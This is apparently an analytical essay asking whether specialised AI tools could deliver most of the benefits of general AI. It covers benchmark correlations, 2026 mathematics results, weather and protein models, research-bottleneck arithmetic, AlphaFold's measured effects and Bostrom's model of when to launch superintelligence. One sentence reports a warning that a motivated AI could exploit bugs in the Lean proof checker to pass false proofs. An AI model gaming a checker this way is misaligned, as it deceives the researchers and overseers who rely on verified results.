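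Researchers often describe this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. If twelve tests measured unrelated skills, the best sum would capture little more than a twelfth of that variation. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 versions of leading models on twelve tests, some based on paid professional work, and found that the best sum captured 79% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% in a similar analysis of 156 models and ten benchmarks.

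Some of this is only because newer models are better at everything. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) removed the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five tests, and the share fell from 90% to 77%. Krakauer also found that the share was 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% among those released after reasoning models appeared. The later group contained only four models, so the drop may be chance. Zhu found a more modest sign of separate skills. With the statistical methods that worked best, three factors predicted a model's score on an unseen test slightly better than one did.

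Even a very strong correlation would not show that one skill depends on the others. Nearly all the models in these samples came from companies that wanted them to be good at everything and spent more on each generation, so the skills could have improved together without depending on each other. The samples also contain few narrow systems. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its index despite being very capable in its own field. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that a single number predicts most scores well, but that specialised models are among the exceptions.

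### A test for narrow projects

The same statistics could help a funder to judge whether a project advances general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed the method for research on AI safety, because they worried that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as gains in safety. They took the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to give each model one capability score. Then they ranked the models by that score and again by a safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed. When there are no ties, the formula is

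correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

where n is the number of models. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 for safety, the correlation is 0.8.

Ren and colleagues counted a correlation with general capabilities below 0.4 as low. For MT-Bench, which tests how well chatbots give the answers people prefer, the correlation was 0.79, higher than the average of about 0.68 between two capability benchmarks. A company could therefore improve its result on this "alignment" test just by training a bigger model.

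A charity could run the same check on a benchmark for crop disease or drug binding. If scores correlated strongly with general capability, a grant that rewarded high scores might pay for a better general model. A low correlation would suggest that the benchmark measures something more specific.

How strongly capability and safety are correlated depends on which models are compared. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined safety benchmarks for AI agents and found that the correlation averaged close to zero among models from the same developer. It also depends on the benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that safety benchmarks with the same label, unlike capability benchmarks, did not rank models consistently. A funder who relied on one benchmark for a project's field could easily be misled.

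A more direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the project's data or method, and compare the gains:

spillover ratio = gain in general capability ÷ gain on the project's own task

Suppose, hypothetically, that a new set of laboratory measurements raises a model's chemistry score by 20 points and its general score by 1. The ratio of general to chemistry gains is 0.05, and the charity has little to worry about. If a new training method raises both scores by 10 points, the ratio is 1, and the project is general AI research even if all its examples come from chemistry.

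Both tests can miss the spillovers that mattered most in the past. AlexNet, for example, would have passed in 2012 because it could only classify photographs. To detect that kind of spillover, somebody would have to try a project's methods on a language model, which would itself advance general AI if the methods worked.

### Many circuits or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model's abilities come from a large collection of separate circuits, each suited to a particular job, or from a single algorithm that the model applies to everything. If the circuits are separate, developers could in principle copy out only the ones for a given job. If there is a single algorithm, a narrow system as strong as a general one could be hard to make, because its strength would come from that general algorithm.

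Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. One underlying ability may drive them all, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them. The analysis also found a weak second pattern, in which Anthropic's Claude models were better at agentic tasks than their overall level suggested, but worse at vision and mathematics. Two facts slightly favour the explanation that the abilities are separate. Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics, and developers spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if improving one ability improved them all.

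The pruning results fit either answer, since separate circuits can share the same neurons. The filtering experiments suggest a mixture. Models trained without text on a subject could not answer questions about it, so their general ability did not supply the facts. But when given a suitable passage, the same models could use new facts from it, a skill they had learned from text on other subjects. A narrow model of chemistry could leave out most of the facts in a general model, but it might still need much of this shared skill.

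Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that no developer has prepared them for. If their scores still followed general capability, that would be evidence for one underlying ability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual.

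## Where specialised systems still beat general ones

The experiments on pruning and filtering used small models, so they provide little evidence about the strongest systems, which can be compared more directly field by field. In late 2026, general-purpose models lead in mathematics, while specialised models lead in weather forecasting and in much of the work on proteins and DNA. Developers often combine the two in drug discovery and driving.

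### From olympiad geometry to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2024 the best AI systems for mathematics were specialised. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, released in January of that year, combined a small language model with ordinary logic software. Geometry proofs often need a point or line that isn't in the original figure. The language model suggested one, the logic software worked out everything that followed, and the two steps were repeated until the system reached a proof or ran out of time. DeepMind trained the language model from scratch on about 100 million computer-generated examples. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program.

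AlphaProof handled branches of mathematics other than geometry. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and the checker supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. In July 2024, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. But people first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the system took up to three days on some problems, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours for the whole exam.

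At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an advanced version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI reasoning model each scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contest's time limits. Aristotle, a specialised system that the start-up Harmonic built to write proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems, so specialised systems had not fallen behind yet. Even Gemini, a general model, had some special preparation, because DeepMind had given it extra training in proving theorems and a collection of good solutions.

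In 2026 AI systems moved on to problems that no one had solved.

| Date in 2026 | Result | System | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | General-purpose |
| 10 August | Proof that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros obey the Riemann hypothesis | Research version of Claude | Probably general-purpose |
| 8 September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | Internal OpenAI model | Probably general-purpose |
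| 6 October | Hundreds of results on open problems | Internal OpenAI model | Probably general-purpose |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claude, working with a mathematician | Probably general-purpose |
| 4 December | Disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | Uncertain |

The first result is the clearest case. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n itself. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with

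number of pairs ≥ n^(1 + δ)

where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. That is tiny, but because it stays fixed as n grows, it contradicts the conjecture. According to OpenAI (2026), the company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, added scaffolding to search for proofs or aimed it at this problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* likewise describes a language model trained for general reasoning.

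The type of system behind the later results has to be inferred. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth solution breaks down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on it. They took 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, according to the company's account quoted by Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, then spent 17 hours writing and checking the Lean version of the proof. At Astra's public prices, the agents' tokens alone would have cost about $6.5 million.

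The agents ran on a stronger model than Astra. 第一财经's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026) calls it OpenAI's next-generation model and reports that it solved up to about 48% of a chosen set of open problems, nearly three times Astra's best. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the October results, describes the model behind them as a frontier model that the company was working to release. A company would be less likely to describe a mathematics-only system this way.

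The October results also needed little special setup. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), and the average one took as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. But the model was far from reliable. It attempted about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so even if each of the 722 papers solved a different problem, it failed on more than four-fifths of them.

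The Riemann hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely the spread of prime numbers follows a simple rule. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a research version of Claude had raised the proportion of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof, but three months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, used Claude to produce one in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checkers. Anthropic may have given its research models extra training in mathematics, so this is weaker evidence about general models than the unit-distance result.

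Ordinary commercial models contributed too. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on Navier–Stokes for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mostly running GPT-5.6 Sol. They published their own results in September and announced a stronger solution in November. Because two experts guided the models, it is unclear how much the models would have achieved alone.

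The most recent result is the hardest to classify as specialised or general. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, and reports that Lean accepted the central theorem. 凤凰网's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) attributes the discovery to an internal OpenAI model. That model could be the general one from September or a version with more mathematical training.

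### Whether mathematics needed a general model

General models probably did well partly because they had learned many areas of mathematics. The unit-distance proof applied advanced algebraic number theory to a simple question about points on a plane, and the connection surprised specialists in both fields. But this breadth is all within one subject, so a model trained on all of mathematics and nothing about law or cooking could have learned the same theory.

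Spending as much on a mathematics-only model as OpenAI and Anthropic spend on general ones would settle this, but nobody has done it. The general models' lead therefore reflects higher spending as well as any advantage of breadth. The lead still matters to a government considering a halt, because if general models had stopped improving after the 2025 olympiad, somebody would have had to build the mathematics-only model first, and these results would probably have come later.

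Such a model might not be a safe substitute. OpenAI argues that the ability to keep a long argument coherent is also useful in biology and engineering, and is part of the company's path towards automated research. Williams points out that improving AI models takes similar mathematical work, but that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A model could then prove the Riemann hypothesis but be bad at ordinary tasks such as planning a wedding. It would be less useful as a general assistant, but it could still speed up AI research, which is one of the dangers the narrow-AI plan is supposed to avoid.

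### Weather forecasts

Specialised systems still beat general ones at weather forecasting. DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next six hours. It divides the globe into about a million points and tracks 227 quantities at each one, such as temperature and wind at different heights, so one snapshot contains about 235 million numbers. A chatbot would need hundreds of millions of tokens to write out one snapshot digit by digit. GraphCast predicts each snapshot using only about 37 million weights.

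Its successor, GenCast, produces many possible forecasts instead of one, so that forecasters can judge how likely a storm is. In December 2024 DeepMind reported that GenCast was more accurate than the leading conventional system, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere, on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. The conventional system belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which began running its own AI model alongside it in February 2025. That November, Google introduced WeatherNext 2 and reported that it beat the company's previous model on 99.9% of combinations of weather variable and forecast length.

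These tests compare specialised models with physics simulations and with each other, so they don't measure how much better the models are than chatbots. They do show that a strong narrow system can be built without a general one. The training data came from decades of measurements, which the European centre had combined with a physics simulation to fill in the gaps, and all of it would still have been available if work on large language models had been halted.

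### Proteins, DNA and drugs

Most published tests of protein prediction compare specialised models with one another. IsoDDE's lead over AlphaFold 3, for example, shows how fast specialised models are improving, but it doesn't measure their lead over general ones. Tetra-1 Preview offers a more direct comparison because it also beat Claude Opus 5.5, a general model. But Tetra-1 reasons in words too, so its success suggests that language can help with protein prediction if the model can also handle structures directly.

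Specialised models are also strong on DNA, even though it is more like text, being a sequence written in four letters. DeepMind's AlphaGenome takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene is in a particular tissue. In June 2025 DeepMind reported that it matched or beat the best earlier models on 24 of 26 tests of predicting what a mutation does. People have written very little about most of the human genome, so a model trained on the internet has little to learn from, even if it can process the letters.

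Results in drug discovery are more mixed. In March 2025 Google released TxGemma, a set of models it made by retraining Gemma 2, a general language model, on data about drugs. Google compared the largest with the best specialised model on each of 66 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic. TxGemma did as well or better on 50 of them and clearly better on 26. An earlier Google model of the same kind had done best on tasks that combined a molecule with words, such as the name of a disease, probably because it had learned something about the diseases from ordinary text.

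Google and Yale went further and turned measurements into text. Their model, C2S-Scale, also started from Gemma 2. It reads each cell as a kind of sentence, made up of gene names listed from most to least active. In October 2025 the researchers reported that the model had identified silmitasertib as a drug that might make some tumours easier for the immune system to recognise. In a laboratory test on human cells, combining the drug with a low dose of interferon, an immune signal, increased the relevant marker by about 50%. This result is early and does not show that the treatment works in patients.

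These retrained models depend on general AI, but only a fairly modest form of it. Google released Gemma 2 in 2024, and anyone can download it. It would still be available if developers stopped training stronger general models, so researchers could keep adapting it to new biological data, though they would miss any improvements a better starting model might have brought.

### Driving

Driverless cars are changing from purely specialised systems into partly general ones. In October 2024 Waymo, Google's sister company, described an experimental driving model based on Gemini. It planned the car's path from camera images, but it could consider only a few frames at a time, did not use lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and needed a lot of computing power.

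By December 2025 Waymo had described a system with two main parts. A fast network combines data from the cameras, lidar and radar, and a slower model, which Waymo trained using Gemini, interprets rare events. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for instance, the lane may be physically clear, but a driver who knows what fire is would still avoid the lane. Waymo uses distillation to make models small and fast enough to run in a car.

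Most driving does not seem to need general knowledge. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, before driving companies began using general models. General knowledge seems to help mainly with events too rare to appear often in driving data. Those events matter a great deal for safety, so a company that could not use general models might have to drive many more miles to find enough examples.

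### An explanation and its exceptions

Across most of these fields, specialised systems lead when the data are measurements that people don't normally put into words, while general models lead when a model can write down its reasoning and a person or program can check it. One explanation is that developers can train general models on existing text about a problem and then reward them for correct answers, but text provides much less of what a model needs for weather and proteins.

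Mukunda (2026) offers a rival explanation in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, arguing that AI has changed programming, mathematics and weather forecasting because all three have plentiful data, quick feedback and clear right answers. This is a reasonable account of where AI succeeds, but it can't explain why general systems lead in some fields and specialised ones in others, since different kinds of system lead in mathematics and weather forecasting even though both fields meet the three conditions.

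| Field | Main data | Speed of checking an answer | Leader in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Written arguments | Fast, if the proof is in Lean | General models |
| Programming | Code and text | Fast | General models |
| Weather | Measurements across the globe | Days | Specialised models |
| Protein structure | Measured shapes | Often months | Specialised models, some using language |
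| Effects of mutations | DNA and laboratory measurements | Weeks or more | Specialised models |
| Drug properties | Molecules and some text | Weeks to years | Mixed |
| Driving | Cameras, lidar and radar | Fast in simulation | Combined systems |
| Chess | Moves | Fast | Specialised programs |

Dedicated chess programs remain far stronger than language models, even though chess moves are easy to write down, a computer can check who won, and much has been written about the game. Chess programs can examine millions of positions a second, whereas a language model has to generate text for each line of play it considers. So specialised systems also have an advantage where success depends on a huge number of small, fast calculations. This may be true of weather forecasting as well.

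C2S-Scale is a milder exception, because its developers found a way to put measurements into words. This loses some information, since a ranked list of genes does not record exactly how active each one is. If researchers find better ways to convert measurements, or build general models that take them in directly, specialised models' lead could shrink. Eight fields are also a small sample, and it is easy to find an explanation that fits results already known. A better test would be to predict which kind of model leads in a field before checking the results. If the explanation is right, for example, specialised models should lead in estimating the properties of new materials and general ones in analysing contracts.

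The explanation mainly helps funders identify projects that do not need a general model. A charity that wants better flood warnings can pay for river measurements and a specialised model, but one that wants to advance mathematics would currently get more from a subscription to a general model.

### General agents that run narrow tools

Whether general or specialised systems perform better matters less when a general agent can use a specialised one. Researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub demonstrated this in 2025 with a "virtual lab", a team of agents based on GPT-4o. A human researcher asked them to design nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, that would bind to new variants of the coronavirus. The agents chose to modify four existing nanobodies and set up a sequence of narrow tools. An ESM model generated candidate mutations, a version of AlphaFold predicted how each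 new nanobody would fit the virus, and Rosetta, an older program, estimated how tightly it would bind.

The agents produced 92 designs, which people then made and tested. More than 90% could be produced in soluble form, and two bound better to recent variants while still binding well to the original virus. GPT-4o needed AlphaFold to predict those structures, and AlphaFold could not have planned the project. The combination worked, but the experiment did not include a human team using the same tools, so it doesn't show how much time the agents saved.

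General agents can also build narrow tools. In September 2025 Google described a system in which Gemini rewrites a scientific program, other software scores the new version on a set task, and a search procedure selects which versions to improve next. The system produced 40 methods for analysing data from single cells that outscored the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard, and 14 models for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States that beat the official combined forecast. The forecasting comparison used past data, so it is weaker evidence than a live trial. Each of these programs does one job and can run without Gemini.

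The first problem this creates for the narrow-AI plan is that better narrow tools make general agents more capable. Lean, for example, was first released in 2013 as software for checking proofs and programs. It has no general intelligence, but AI developers now use it to find out which of their models' proofs are right. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that no AI result with a Lean proof had needed to be withdrawn, while several without one had. He also warned that a motivated AI could exploit bugs in Lean to "prove" something false, which is a good reason to use several checkers, as mathematicians did for the Riemann hypothesis.

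Narrow tools can speed up the training of general models. AlphaEvolve, another Gemini-based system that writes and tests programs, found a better way to divide up matrix multiplications on Google's chips. In May 2025 DeepMind reported that this made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The saving is small, but the program it found does only one very narrow task. Some narrow tools, such as nanobody predictors, have no such effect.

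The second problem is that holding back general agents would slow the making of narrow tools. How much depends on whether a halt removes the agents or only stops them improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new tool takes 24 months, of which 18 are programming and computer experiments and 6 are collecting data in a laboratory. If agents speed up only the computer work, then

time needed = 6 + 18 ÷ (speed-up from agents)

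Agents that work five times as fast as people cut the total time per tool from 24 months to 9.6. Agents that work twenty times as fast would cut it to 6.9. Halting development at the first kind of agent would add 2.7 months per tool, while banning agents altogether would add more than a year. The loss from a halt would be larger if better agents could also run the laboratory or build tools that today's agents cannot build at any speed.

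The teams that built AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast had no general agents to write their software, so people can make excellent narrow tools without such agents. But those teams worked at one of the world's best-funded AI laboratories. A hospital or small university department that cannot hire machine-learning experts stands to gain more from these agents, and would lose more if governments took them away.

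## How much of the benefit narrow AI could deliver

The case for holding back general AI is much stronger if narrow tools can deliver most of the benefits. But even an excellent tool may speed up research very little, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents a model for estimating how much difference AI makes.

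### Bottlenecks in research

Jones divides research into tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the results. A laboratory with a fixed budget spends it on whatever mix of people and machines gives the fastest progress. The effect of AI then depends on what share of the tasks it does, how well it does them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold things up. The basic formula is

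rate of progress ∝ (average over all tasks of output^θ)^(1/θ)

The bottleneck parameter, θ, determines how far a high output at one task can make up for a low output at another. If two tasks each have an output of 1 and AI raises one of them to a million, a θ of 1 gives an ordinary average, and progress becomes about 500,000 times as fast. A θ of −1 gives the harmonic mean, in which small values count most, and progress never quite doubles. As θ falls towards minus infinity, only the weakest task matters.

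Jones uses earlier estimates from hundreds of scientific and technological fields to put θ near −1 for the median field, and thinks it is below zero in all of them. Those estimates came from differences between researchers rather than machines, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. Experience in Jones's own field, economics, also suggests that θ is negative. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has improved far less.

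Now suppose AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that take a share s of research spending, so that they cost nothing. Then

speed-up = (1 − s)^(−1/b), where b = θ ÷ (θ − 1)

When θ is −1, b is ½ and the speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − s)². The term is squared because making tasks free speeds up progress in two ways. If all tasks cost the same and AI makes half of them free, the laboratory can spend twice as much on each of the others, which doubles their output. The free tasks also no longer lower the average, which doubles that average again, so progress is four times as fast.

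| Share of spending on tasks that AI makes free | Weaker bottlenecks (θ = −½) | Median field (θ = −1) | Strongest bottlenecks (θ → −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| One sixth | 1.73 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| One third | 3.38 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| Half | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

About two-thirds of research spending goes on people, and the rest on equipment, materials and buildings. If AI did everything in that third infinitely well, research in the median field would go 2.25 times as fast. But AI cannot replace a building or a microscope, so Jones also considers a case where it covers only half of that third, or a sixth of all spending, and research would go 1.44 times as fast. A single narrow tool would cover much less, plausibly 5%, though nobody has measured it. At 5%, research would go about 1.11 times as fast.

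Jones's view of AlphaFold fits this result. He cites it as a radical improvement at a few important tasks that does not by itself speed up drug design very much.

A small speed-up can still matter a great deal if it lasts. Jones thinks gains of 1.2 or 1.5 times are much more feasible than tenfold ones. Raising yearly productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, about 1.44 times as fast, would multiply living standards by about 50 over 150 years, compared with about 15 at the old rate. But the speed-ups in the table are only initial, and they would shrink if discoveries became harder as researchers used up the easier ones.

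### Many tools together

Narrow AI would deliver the most benefit as a large collection of tools. Ten tools that each covered a different 5% of spending would together cover half of it and make progress in the median field four times as fast. Each tool would add more speed than the one before, because fewer other tasks would be left slowing progress. The first would raise the speed from 1 to 1.11 times the original, and the tenth from 3.3 to 4 times. A funder who judged each tool by what it achieved alone would therefore undervalue the whole collection.

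The same arithmetic also strengthens the case for going beyond narrow AI. If a general system covered 90% of spending instead of half, the speed-up would rise from fourfold to a hundredfold. The tasks that narrow tools leave undone are the most valuable ones to automate. The tenfold speed-up that Amodei expects from virtual biologists would require AI to cover about 68% of spending.

Covering even half of spending would be difficult. Most of the money goes on people, so narrow tools would have to take over a good deal of human work as well as the work of machines. If they did a quarter of the human work and half of everything else, they would cover a third of spending, for a speed-up of 2.25. Real tools also wouldn't make tasks free. If tools that covered half of spending cut the cost of those tasks to a tenth, the speed-up would be 2.3 instead of 4.

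How much general AI could add depends on the field. In pure mathematics nearly all the work is thinking, so a system that could do all of it might speed up progress enormously. Experiments are a much larger part of the work in drug development and particle physics, and Jones expects even superintelligence might speed up these fields only modestly. Suppose half of the spending in some branch of medicine goes on experiments that no AI can do. General AI could then speed up progress by at most a factor of 4, while narrow tools that covered a third of the spending would speed it up by a factor of 2.25. Narrow AI can therefore deliver a larger share of the possible gains in medicine than in mathematics.

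The model probably understates some bottlenecks. It assumes a laboratory can speed up the remaining tasks by spending the money it has saved, but a laboratory can't find out within one year whether a drug prevents deaths over five years, however much it spends. On the other hand, the model's list of tasks is fixed, so it leaves out new kinds of research that a tool makes possible.

### What AlphaFold changed

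AlphaFold is a good test because it does one well-defined task and biologists have had free access to its predictions since July 2021. Finding a protein's structure by experiment can cost $100,000 or more, so if predictions were a complete substitute, biologists should have done fewer of these experiments since then.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the number of new experimental protein structures hardly changed after AlphaFold's release. Scientists had collected the data for most of the latest structures after the release, so they were not just finishing old projects. One reason they still do these experiments is that AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, while biologists often want to know its shape when attached to a particular drug or another protein.

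Biologists do use AlphaFold's predictions to make experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, they fire X-rays at a crystal of a protein and work out the protein's shape from the resulting pattern. This is easier if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein. By the end of the period, more than half of the starting shapes that biologists reported for proteins with no similar experimental structure came from AlphaFold. So AlphaFold has made part of the task easier, but Jones's formula assumes that the whole task becomes free.

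To measure the effect on other research, Hill and Stein followed about 547,000 proteins from 2017 to 2024. Roughly 8% already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold added little to what biologists knew about their shapes. For the rest, it provided a great deal of new information. The effect of AlphaFold is then

effect = (growth in papers on unsolved proteins) ÷ (growth in papers on solved proteins) − 1

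where growth means the number of papers after the release divided by the number before. By this measure, AlphaFold increased basic research on the unsolved proteins by 16% to 25%, and by 35% to 40% in 2024 alone. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, which makes the comparison more convincing.

The increase in protein research as a whole must be smaller. Solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so the unsolved ones accounted for only about half of the research. AlphaFold raised the total by roughly 5% to 15% if it took no attention away from solved proteins, and by less if some researchers switched from solved proteins to unsolved ones. The 5% to 15% estimate is close to the 11% increase (a factor of 1.11) from Jones's formula, but the agreement may be luck, because the 5% share was an assumption and papers are a crude measure of progress.

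*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) reported a much larger effect on experiments. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures, but they published only 2.5% more papers, and laboratories published 5.1% more. Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, acknowledges that Google DeepMind supported it.

AlphaFold's users produced nearly 50% more structures, but the total stayed the same. The users' higher output probably reflects that the most productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold first. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to correct for this by matching researchers with similar records, but matched researchers can still differ in ambition or funding. Hill and Stein's count of all new structures is better evidence of what happened to the field.

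The effect on medicine is less clear. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold 2, but no more likely to cite the researchers who used it. Innovation Growth Lab describes the effect on applied innovation as moderate and mixed. Hill and Stein found no sign that early drug discovery tests, in which researchers check whether small molecules bind to a protein, had shifted towards proteins with newly predicted structures. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret.

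If the result is right, it is a clear example of a bottleneck. A drug developer has little use for a protein's shape without knowing what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease. Finding that out takes years of work with cells and animals. Hill and Stein did find an increase in basic research on how proteins with newly predicted structures relate to disease, so drug research on those proteins may follow.

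### AI-designed drugs in trials

New drugs usually go through three phases of clinical trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 checks for early signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it on many more patients. Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 21 of 24 drugs discovered with AI had succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, only 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about the usual rate.

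Ten drugs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern makes sense. AI may be better at designing molecules that the body tolerates than at identifying which proteins to target, and a safe molecule aimed at the wrong protein will pass phase 1 but fail phase 2.

Individual drugs have had mixed results too. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. In 2025, Recursion dropped a drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. Verge Genomics' drug for motor neurone disease also failed. In July 2026, Bilodeau was still looking to a few closely watched drugs for signs of whether the approach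 works (*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

Better molecules could help even if trials take just as long. A drug's chance of reaching patients is

chance of approval = P(passes phase 1) × P(passes phase 2) × P(passes phase 3 and review)

If AI raised the first figure from 60% to 88% and the others stayed the same, nearly one and a half times as many of the drugs that enter trials would reach patients, and this gain does not require a general system.

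Isomorphic Labs is the most direct attempt to turn AlphaFold into medicines. It has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds since March 2025, according to *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). But five years after its founding, it has not begun a clinical trial. In February 2026 it hoped to start trials by the end of the year, and Hassabis, who runs the company, said that moving drug discovery from the laboratory to the computer could make it "1,000 times more efficient" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*). In November the company announced positive laboratory results for cancer and immune diseases, but was still moving its first drugs towards trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

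Investors expect a great deal, but their funding is not evidence that patients will benefit. Any success would also not come from narrow AI alone, because Isomorphic combines its prediction models with agents that it says "reason over highly complex biological systems". It has not said whether general language models power these agents. It also plans to spend part of the new funding on understanding diseases and preparing for trials, work that would remain even with better predictions.

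General AI would face many of the same delays. Carl Benedikt Frey of the University of Oxford argues in the Taipei Times that even a machine that could do any cognitive task would not improve lives until its medicines had been tested, approved and manufactured. Suppose that designing a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. Tools that made design instant would cut the total from twelve years to eight, and general AI could cut it further only by speeding up the trials. It might plan them better and find suitable patients faster, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether the patients recovered.

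### The cost of waiting

If narrow AI delivers only part of the benefit, waiting for safer general AI will mean more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tried to work out how long the wait should be, counting only the interests of people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

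The simplest version is a choice between building superintelligence at once and never building it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and that medicine developed by a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years, which is what people would get if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the probability that it kills everyone, then launching gives people more years on average when

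(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's model, it is worth waiting another year roughly as long as

fall in the risk over the year > chance of dying during the year × chance that a launch would go well

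Suppose the risk is 50% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. But 2.5% of people will die during that year, and each of them loses a 50% chance of seeing a successful launch, which is an average loss of 1.25 points. People should therefore wait until the yearly reduction in risk no longer exceeds the yearly loss from these deaths.

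The best delay varies enormously with the assumptions, as these results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay | Best delay if people discount future years by 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A tenth | None | None |
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | A tenth | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | A hundredth | None | 29 years |
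| 50% | None | None | Never launch |
| 95% | A tenth | 15.5 years | 17.4 years |

Two people who accept the model can still disagree by a decade about when to launch if one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 50%. At a risk of 50% with no progress on safety, the model's answer is either to launch at once or never to launch, depending only on how much people care about the distant future. So the model helps show which assumptions matter, but it cannot settle the argument between people who disagree about the risk.

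Bostrom overstates the harm of short delays by assuming that 2.5% of people die each year, to match a remaining life of 40 years. The actual rate is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because many people are young. Using the lower rate for the first years would favour a longer wait.

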